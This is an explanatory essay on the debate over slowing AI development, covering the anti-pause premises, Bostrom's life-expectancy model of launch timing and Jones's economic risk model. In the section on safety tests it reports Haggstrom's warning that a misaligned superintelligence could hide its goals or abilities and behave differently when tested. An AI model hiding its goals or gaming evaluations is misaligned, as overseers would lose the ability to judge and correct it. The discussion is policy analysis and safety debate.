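# The case against slowing AI development, and whether safety work can keep pace alongside it

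## The argument against slowing AI, and the case it answers

The debate over slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether companies and governments should hold back the development of more capable AI systems until researchers know how to make them safe. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued about this for years before an open letter brought the debate to the wider public in March 2023. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for a slower pace, and President Trump rejected the idea. Many people who build, fund or govern AI also think nobody should slow it, though not always for his reasons.

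Both sides are concerned with transformative AI, which would change the economy and science at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. "The frontier" refers both to the companies closest to building either, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to the most capable models at a given time. These companies do capability research, which makes models able to do more, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes testing, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend).

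"Slowing" can mean a pause, in which developers stop training more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. It can also mean pacing, in which capabilities keep growing but slowly enough to give safety work more time. Much of the recent worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Progress could then become too fast for people to check.

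### What the open letters asked for

People who argue against "the pause" are often answering a demand that their opponents no longer make. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but companies went on to train more powerful models. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the US frontier AI companies signed a third letter. Its central request, quoted by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute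 for Progress, an American think tank, was that the government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not say when it should happen.

### The four premises

The case against slowing rests on four claims, and its defenders tend to run them together:

1. The benefits of advanced AI are so large that delay costs lives and wealth.
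2. Development continues whatever any company or country declares.
3. It is therefore better that a careful company or a democratic country leads.
4. Safety research can run in parallel with capability research, and needs frontier models to work on.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. He has a personal reason to hurry, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promises new drugs, materials and sources of energy, and compares the overall effect to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance arriving together. A Czech opinion piece in Hospodářské noviny, *Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel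 také* ("Slowing AI is unethical, but so is racing without rules"), argues that much of the harm from delay would fall on the poorest. It cites a 2024 World Bank trial in Edo state, Nigeria, where secondary-school pupils with an AI tutor progressed in six weeks as far as others do in one and a half to two years.

How much harm a delay does also depends on whose lives count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, many of whom will die of age or illness if cures come late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has expressed this idea as a calculation of life expectancy. The impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future, so a few years of delay matter little compared with the loss of every later generation.

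*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post published on the web forum LessWrong on 30 November, argues forcefully against any pause in AI development. It holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Its argument about timing is economic. It attributes AI progress to long-run improvement in computer chips and growth in investment, and claims that investment depends on momentum and that investors are easily frightened. It concludes that a pause would break the momentum, restarting would be hard, and the probable result would be an "AI winter", a long period with little money and little progress.

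The White House's own officials weaken the claim about benefits when they write in the Action Plan that the bottleneck today is not necessarily the supply of models but slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in fields such as health care. The Nigerian trial is consistent with this. It used a 2024 model, with teachers present throughout, and schools could spread such tutoring widely without any new model. Slowing frontier development would do little to delay these benefits. It would do more to delay the cures that Amodei expects, if those depend on systems that do not exist yet.

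The second claim, that development will go on regardless, is mostly about China. In PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026), the commentator John Stossel argues that innovation will not stop if American companies slow down. He quotes the policy writer Adam Thierer, who expects Chinese systems to bring censorship and surveillance wherever people use them. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American call for pacing a "Cold War tactic", which gives the claim some support.

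The next argument is about leadership, and it has a national and a corporate version. US Vice President Vance (2025) gave the national version at a Paris summit in February 2025, in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He promised that the most powerful systems would be American, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and warned that restricting development would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, also quotes his caveat that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". The Action Plan followed that July and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military rewards. Trump made the same point in September 2026 with "Whoever wins AI, wins!", quoted by Thornhill in *Going faster will only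 slow AI down*.

Amodei makes the corporate version of the argument, which he calls a "race to the top". A careful company sets an example, and market pressure makes rivals copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He gives the example of candidates who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. This is his account of his own firm, and it shows at most that rivals copy what helps them hire. A harder test is whether they would copy a practice that delayed them by months.

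The last issue is safety research. The Action Plan concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It directs DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which appears in the chapter on accelerating innovation. The stated reason is that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they cannot predict. The Czech piece explicitly proposes spending enough on safety that AI can advance as fast as possible. Amodei argues that such research needs strong models. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive or act coherently in the world, so studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

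### How the premises depend on one another

The claim about benefits gives a reason to go faster, but it isn't enough to work out how fast. Delay loses benefits but may also lower the chance of catastrophe, and the claim covers only the lost benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay cut the chance of losing everything from 10 to 9 per cent. The delay would be worthwhile for anyone who values what a catastrophe would destroy at more than a hundred times that year's benefits. Knowing which diseases AI could cure doesn't help us estimate how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, or whether it would reduce it at all.

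The claims about continuation and leadership do not favour speed, and a person who would much prefer a slower world can believe both and join a frontier company with regret. The leadership claim depends on the continuation claim, because if everyone would stop once the leader stopped, there would be no rival to stay ahead of. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Fast following, the progress that a trailing developer gains from the leader's work, shortens that time. The follower may copy published methods or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A careful leader that pushes ahead therefore speeds up its less careful rivals, as Amodei grants when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

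Without parallel safety research, leadership in AI protects nobody from a system its builders cannot control, because the careful company would just be the first to build a dangerous system. A democratic lead would still guard against misuse by authoritarian states, but only if the winner can control what it has built. Amodei seems to accept that the case for leading depends on safety work. He argues that a stop or a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and building AI safely is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

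Two of the premises also conflict. A slowdown can't cause millions of deaths through delay if development continues regardless. The premises are consistent only if they concern different things, such as a pause by one country, which would be futile, and a pause by all countries, which would be harmful. Wolajacy's essay illustrates the conflict, since its warning of an AI winter assumes that a pause would be too effective. Other opponents of pausing fear an overhang, in which computing power or methods accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. A pause might lead to a winter or to a jump, but it is hard to see how it could lead to both.

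The premise about safety research needs the most scrutiny because it combines a claim about the pace of that research with a claim about the models it needs to study. Safety teams do work alongside capability teams, but the argument requires them to keep up. Economists would describe this in terms of the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens given that it has not happened yet, and safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard of catastrophe. If each new generation of models raises the hazard faster than the research lowers it, the hazard will keep rising despite the parallel work. The need for frontier models was a reason against pausing in 2023, but it has since become a reason to slow down. Amodei describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, and concludes that researchers should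 have more time with them before much stronger ones arrive.

### The opposing case

Those who want to slow AI say that its risks may grow faster than safety work can address them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest version of this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow a modern AI system through training rather than designing it part by part, and that training does not let them choose what goals the system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence with goals even somewhat different from ours would have no reason to leave people the resources they live on, and nobody would survive a failed first attempt to try again. They conclude that it makes no difference which company or country builds it first, and they want an international ban.

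Many researchers reject this. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect". Amodei has objected that such pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, since the argument rests on an unstated assumption that the AI is fixed on one narrow goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, answers that the argument does not make this assumption, because power is useful for almost any set of goals, broad or narrow. He seems right about that, but his answer does not show how likely training is to produce dangerous goals, and Amodei and his critics still strongly disagree about this.

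People can favour slowing AI development without taking a view on whether it could cause extinction. Fist and Khan argue that serious harm becomes more likely if automated research improves models much faster than companies improve their monitoring and control, and that competition makes this worse by pushing money towards capabilities. Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees a mismatch in the companies' claims, because they predict superhuman systems within years but also suggest that those years leave room to work on alignment by trial and error.

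Competition is the other half of the case. A company that holds back a model for three months of testing loses revenue and customers to rivals that ship, and its managers know this when they decide whether to test. Governments that might otherwise impose the delay on everyone face the same pressure. Each company or government has a reason to continue if it believes the others will, so the claim that development cannot stop is partly true because people believe it. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Amodei, saying that he describes the danger and then commits himself to the race, arguing that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, and relies on his race to the top to counteract it.

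Thornhill's reply to the argument from benefits is that a disaster caused by weak safeguards could set off a public backlash and heavy-handed regulation, and the benefits would then arrive later than if the companies had been careful.

### Who holds what

| | Do the benefits rule out delay? | Will development continue regardless? | Does it matter who leads? | Can safety work keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
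| US government | Yes | Yes, rivals are racing | Yes, the United States must win | Funds it as part of going faster |
| Amodei | They rule out stopping, not pacing | Stopping is infeasible | Yes | Only if capabilities slow down |
| AI Futures Project | No | Not settled until talks with China have failed | Yes, as a fallback | Not within the present US lead |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | No, a treaty could stop it | No | No |

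By September 2026, the dispute was no longer simply between industry and its critics. Goertzel counts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who quickly backed Amodei's call for pacing, and describes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as more cautious. Il Foglio's *With AI, slowing down can be harmful* (2026) also lists Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as a supporter. Trump disagreed, and on 14 September he rejected calls for AI safety rules for the third time in three days, according to Herb Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). Il Foglio also reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, saw the executives' appeal as a ploy to entrench the leading firms, a suspicion Vance had already voiced in Paris. The suspicion may well be justified, but a rule that benefits those firms can still be needed.

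The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, is closer to Amodei's position than its call for a pause suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as the country can without losing. He therefore accepts the argument for leading, but only as a last resort. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If Amodei is right, the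 United States could use part of its lead for safety work and stay ahead, but if Lifland is right, the lead is too short and the time has to come from an agreement with China.

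## Bostrom's life-expectancy model of when to launch superintelligence

The premise about benefits has the most detailed defence of the four. Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the world should launch a superintelligence if the only aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives they can expect. In most of the cases he works through, the best time is within a few years, even when the launch has a substantial chance of killing everyone. He uses "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) interchangeably because his argument doesn't depend on the distinction.

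Bostrom compares AI development to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. A patient who declines the operation faces a small daily chance of death that adds up until it is fatal. The operation itself carries a large risk, but could give the patient many healthy years. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, but has to live with the disease in the meantime. The disease stands for the ordinary causes of death, which kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects a superintelligence with the right goals to cure most of these causes. Like wolajacy, he points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, though over decades.

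One weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient accepts the risk for himself, while launching superintelligence would impose it on everyone, including people who would have refused.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person another 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, and a person who faced it indefinitely would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

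(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance of failure. The two sides are equal when x is about 97 per cent.

The general formula uses hazards instead of lifespans. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now beats never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

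With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, this gives 97 per cent again. The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence would lengthen or improve life. If it raised remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. If all 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is about life expectancy, and it would be a mistake to read it as a risk worth taking. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years would pass the test, since it raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a gain in life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

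### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the most plausible option, which is to launch later when the risk is lower. To include it, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe at a steady rate. If the chance starts at P₀ and falls at rate λ, it is P₀e^(−λt) after t years. Write P for that chance at the moment of launch. A person's expected remaining years are then

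E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁

The first part is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch works and by the years of life that follow.

To find the best moment, consider what a little more waiting does, expressed per year. People gain the year itself, and they gain λP × 1,400 years because the launch has become safer. They lose m₀ × (1 − P) × 1,400 years, because some of them die before a launch that would have saved them. Waiting pays as long as the gains exceed the loss, which is until the risk has fallen to

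P = (m₀ − m₁) / (λ + m₀)

If the starting risk that everyone dies is 50 per cent, another year of waiting costs 17.5 expected years of life in the model. At λ = 0.1, that year also gains 71 expected years, so people should wait. At λ = 0.01 it gains only 8, so they should launch at once despite the 50 per cent risk.

| Rate at which risk falls (λ) | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
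|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | About 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | About 4.8 years |

The recommended wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. Very fast progress makes it worth holding out for a much lower risk, but research reaches that level quickly. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a maximum wait of about 9.6 years, when λ is around 0.08.

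The paper's appendix contains the same rule, solved for the waiting time. Its tables measure progress by the yearly percentage fall in risk instead of λ, and a fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to λ = 0.105. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong lists a wait of 9.4 years if progress is 10 per cent a year and 3.9 years if it is 50 per cent. Both figures agree with the formula. One entry, for a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, is 14.3 years in the table, but the formula gives about 31. Because 14.3 is the correct figure for the neighbouring column, this looks like a copying error, and it does not affect the argument.

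### Discounting, quality of life, risk aversion and priority

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The first is discounting, which here means valuing a year of life less simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an expectation of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while an expectation of 40 years is worth 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, because the original result depends on centuries of extra life and discounting removes most of their value.

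The prospect of better lives after the launch, by contrast, favours launching sooner, since each year of waiting is spent in worse conditions. But with a 3 per cent discount rate and risk falling by 10 per cent a year, waiting is still better at any risk above about 34 per cent, however good life after the launch would be, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. The effect of discounting also depends on how good life becomes. Starting from a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays equally good, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

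Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. Bostrom represents this risk aversion with a standard utility function in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, and takes its curvature (0.26) from studies in health economics. This implies only mild caution. Ignoring discounting, someone with this utility function and 40 years left would take the coin flip if heads gave them about 102 years, a bet many people would surely still refuse.

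The table shows the waits as he adds each assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
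| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

If progress is reasonably quick, the wait is roughly a decade or less whatever the other assumptions, but if progress is slow, it varies from no wait at all to a generation. Even in the cautious version, the launch goes ahead with a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe (middle column of its row).

The last adjustment gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this narrows the gap in remaining years between poor and rich countries without closing it. He rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, which would favour a longer wait. It holds that a life is more or less complete at about seventy, so the old gain little from a launch and the young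 could lose their normal span. Bostrom argues that extra years seem unattractive in old age because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Hurry first, then pause

A steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom replaces it with rates that vary by phase. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems, and he assumes that the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year. Phase 2 begins when a system is ready but not yet deployed. Researchers can then study that system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70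 per cent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that.

The best plan in most of these scenarios includes a short pause between having AGI and deploying it. The pauses tend to last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly when one of Bostrom's periods of progress ends and a slower one begins, so their lengths mostly reflect the schedule he put in. He gives reasons for the windfall but no measurements, though Amodei's argument that researchers learn most from strong models gives it some support. Anyone who expects a smaller or later windfall will get different pauses.

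If people can also speed up Phase 1, doing so is often best in the model. Bostrom condenses the advice to "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launch. Suppose AGI would normally take 20 years, the risk starts at 50 per cent, and safety research reduces it by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. The best plan is to skip the 20 years, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26 per cent. Waiting the 20 years and then pausing would cut the risk to about 10 per cent. Launching early is still better in the model, despite the extra 16 points of risk, because by its assumptions about two-fifths of the people alive today would die during those 20 years.

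Bostrom assumes that the only downside of hurrying through Phase 1 is the loss of years of safety research. If hurrying also made developers more competitive and less willing to pause at the end of Phase 1, the plan could lose most of its safety gains, which come from that pause. He does recognise that nobody fully controls the timing, and suggests that a pause may be easier to choose than the speed of Phase 1.

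Bostrom also lets the ordinary death rate change. Systems just short of AGI might spread biological weapons or set off a war, and that added danger would favour shorter pauses. A breakthrough against ageing would favour longer ones. He calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. With AGI already available and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary mortality drops to its post-launch level, and to 14.9 years if people also discount the future at 1.5 per cent instead of 3. This suggests that another way to save lives is to spend heavily on medicine and take longer over AI. Replying to readers on LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline. He does not estimate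 how likely a breakthrough against ageing is.

### Adding safety tests

In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. When AGI arrives, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails equals its risk at that moment. After each result, the decision-maker updates their estimate of the risk and chooses whether to launch or keep working.

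The seven values average 50 per cent. By the first test, a little over two months into the pause, safety work has lowered the average to 40 per cent. A pass lowers it further, to about 24 per cent, and a fail raises it to about 64 per cent. A single test is therefore informative, but it takes repeated passes to distinguish a fairly safe system from a safe one.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing can either delay the launch or bring it forward. If AGI is available immediately and later progress is slow, tests move the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If later progress is faster, they move the average launch from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing. The overall gain is small in every scenario, at most 3.6 per cent, which Bostrom attributes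 partly to how infrequent and insensitive he made the tests.

Here Bostrom recommends a policy of launching when the evidence is good and holding back when it is bad, rather than a fixed date. He adds that this works only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. The tests must also be reliable. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or abilities. In the model, a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, but this would not hold for a system that could recognise when it was being tested.

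### Who dies during the wait

Under the timing rule, everyone has the same yearly risk of death, one in 40. This rate matches the average remaining lifespan but greatly overstates how many people die in the near future. Among about eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or slightly less than 0.8 per cent of the population, because most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away.

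This matters because the harm of waiting a year depends on who dies in that year. With 0.8 per cent in the formula instead of 2.5, the risk above which waiting is worthwhile falls from 19 to about 7 per cent at λ = 0.1, and the optimal wait grows from 9.5 years to about 20. At λ = 0.01, launching at once is no longer the best choice. Death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, so the true optimal wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, but still well above the single-digit waits that Bostrom calls typical. The constant hazard also produces some absurdly long waits. With discounting, a 50 per cent risk and progress of 0.1 per cent a year, the model gives an optimal wait of 142 years, by which time everyone it is meant to benefit would be dead.

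The average hides an even larger conflict between age groups. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everybody after a successful launch. In the basic model, that person loses nothing by waiting while it stays that low, and should wait for any further reduction in risk. Someone who expects to live ten more years should launch almost immediately at a 50 per cent risk, even with λ at 0.1. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He also concludes that the effects of people's concern for their families roughly cancel out, since grandparents want more time for their grandchildren and grandchildren want a cure for their grandparents. This may be true of how much people care, but it does not settle what a society may do to its children, who have the most to lose from an early launch and cannot agree to it.

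The assumed length of life after the launch matters nearly as much. If success added only 20 years, the wait at λ = 0.1 would again be about 20 years, because people who died during the delay would lose much less life. Some LessWrong readers also objected that the model has no outcome worse than death. One of them, writing as cousin_it, thinks a small group could align a superintelligence to itself and keep everybody else in permanent servitude. The model gives life after a successful launch a positive value, so it counts such a future as a success.

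### Counting only people who exist

The analysis so far takes the person-affecting view, which is what most critics attack. On the impersonal view, the main cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity before the launch, rather than the deaths of individuals, because other people will live after them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year. By the same reasoning, it is then best to wait until the risk from launching has fallen to about 1 per cent, which takes 39 years if that risk starts at 50 per cent and λ = 0.1.

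Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind. In *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper, he set out how much value humanity loses by developing technology late, and showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. If humanity could last another million years, a century of delay would use up one ten-thousandth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. In a later paper, which Haggstrom quotes, he put the value of cutting that risk by a millionth of one percentage point at at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. The 2003 and 2026 papers do not contradict each other, because Bostrom answers the same question in them for different groups of people. The choice of group accounts for most of the difference between waiting a few years and waiting for generations.

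In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that this choice decides the answer before the calculation starts. He wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He added that people today care about what comes after them, and that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations with debts. He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one view in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is worth working out what each view implies.

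Both have a point, and a small extension of the model shows where they disagree. Suppose everyone alive today valued humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as 40 years of their own life. At λ = 0.1, the wait would go from 9.5 years to about 9.7. If they valued it as much as 1,400 years, the wait would be about 17.5 years. Mild concern for the future therefore changes very little as long as the potential gain from superintelligence is so large, and Habryka's argument requires people to care about the future a great deal. Another participant in the discussion doubted that they do, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But Habryka had told Bostrom that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, which the basic model would count as no loss.

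Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised the related objection that the model counts only how long and how well people live, although people also want their children to have good lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. He also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient, since a social planner decides whether and when to operate. Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that one can study a launch's consequences without settling who should decide on the launch.

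Haggstrom considers this a serious omission. He wants informed consent before anyone takes what he calls the most momentous action in history. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor the paper has survey evidence on this question, and the paper's estimates of risk aversion come from questions about ordinary lifespans.

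### From the model to a policy

Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's decision to leave the impersonal view for later a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion by saying that he only followed one perspective to see where it led, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The wording makes the paper easy to quote that way. One version calls it "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong calls this only "plausible". In both versions, the claim depends on the assumed centuries of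 extra life.

Someone who concludes from the model that waiting is best may still have no good way to bring it about, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Bad regulation could add paperwork without reducing the danger. Development might move to less scrupulous countries, go underground or continue in the military under a national security exemption. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating, and the campaign could convince them that AI is worth racing for. People might stop listening to those who gave warnings if nothing terrible followed. A pause might cause a recession, leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce, or build up an overhang. Enforcing it could require a powerful apparatus of control. The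 campaign could radicalise some of its supporters and lead AI companies to sideline their safety researchers. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban.

Bostrom calls these outcomes "quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. Some of them exclude each other; for example, a pause that developers escape by moving abroad can't also be a permanent worldwide ban. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research offered as a compromise.

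How a pause comes about affects which of these dangers apply. Bostrom sees the fewest problems when a leading developer uses up some of its own lead, since this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. However, he writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. A lead that short might cover the first 3.6 months of his safety windfall, but not the 1.3 years that many of his scenarios call for. A moratorium by one government could last longer, but it would carry more risk of bureaucracy and of a shift to military work. A worldwide ban could last longest and might never end. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests that both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle. This arrangement would take years to prepare, so even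 people who accept his advice to hurry have a reason to start preparing it.

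## Economic models of growth, catastrophe and safety research

Bostrom counts the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Economists have built similar models that also include income. In these models, the chance of extinction worth accepting for AI ranges from zero to more than 90 per cent, depending mostly on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already comfortable and whether AI would make them live longer. Other economists ask whether growth could make the world safer, and how productive safety research must be for a slowdown to be worthwhile.

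### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; later version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, it enjoys the higher consumption forever.

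Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate values a year of life at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Jones assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, another year costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and brings in 10, so the planner continues. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need additional money less. The planner stops when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example.

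How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra money falls. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so v rises slowly. It reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, which takes 40 years of AI-driven growth. By then the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 per cent.

Economists often assume that the value of money falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure the speed with a number, γ, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. When γ is above 1, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at an accumulated risk of 2 per cent.

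The 33 per cent result depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody has an estimate precise enough to tell whether the risk from AI is above or below that threshold.

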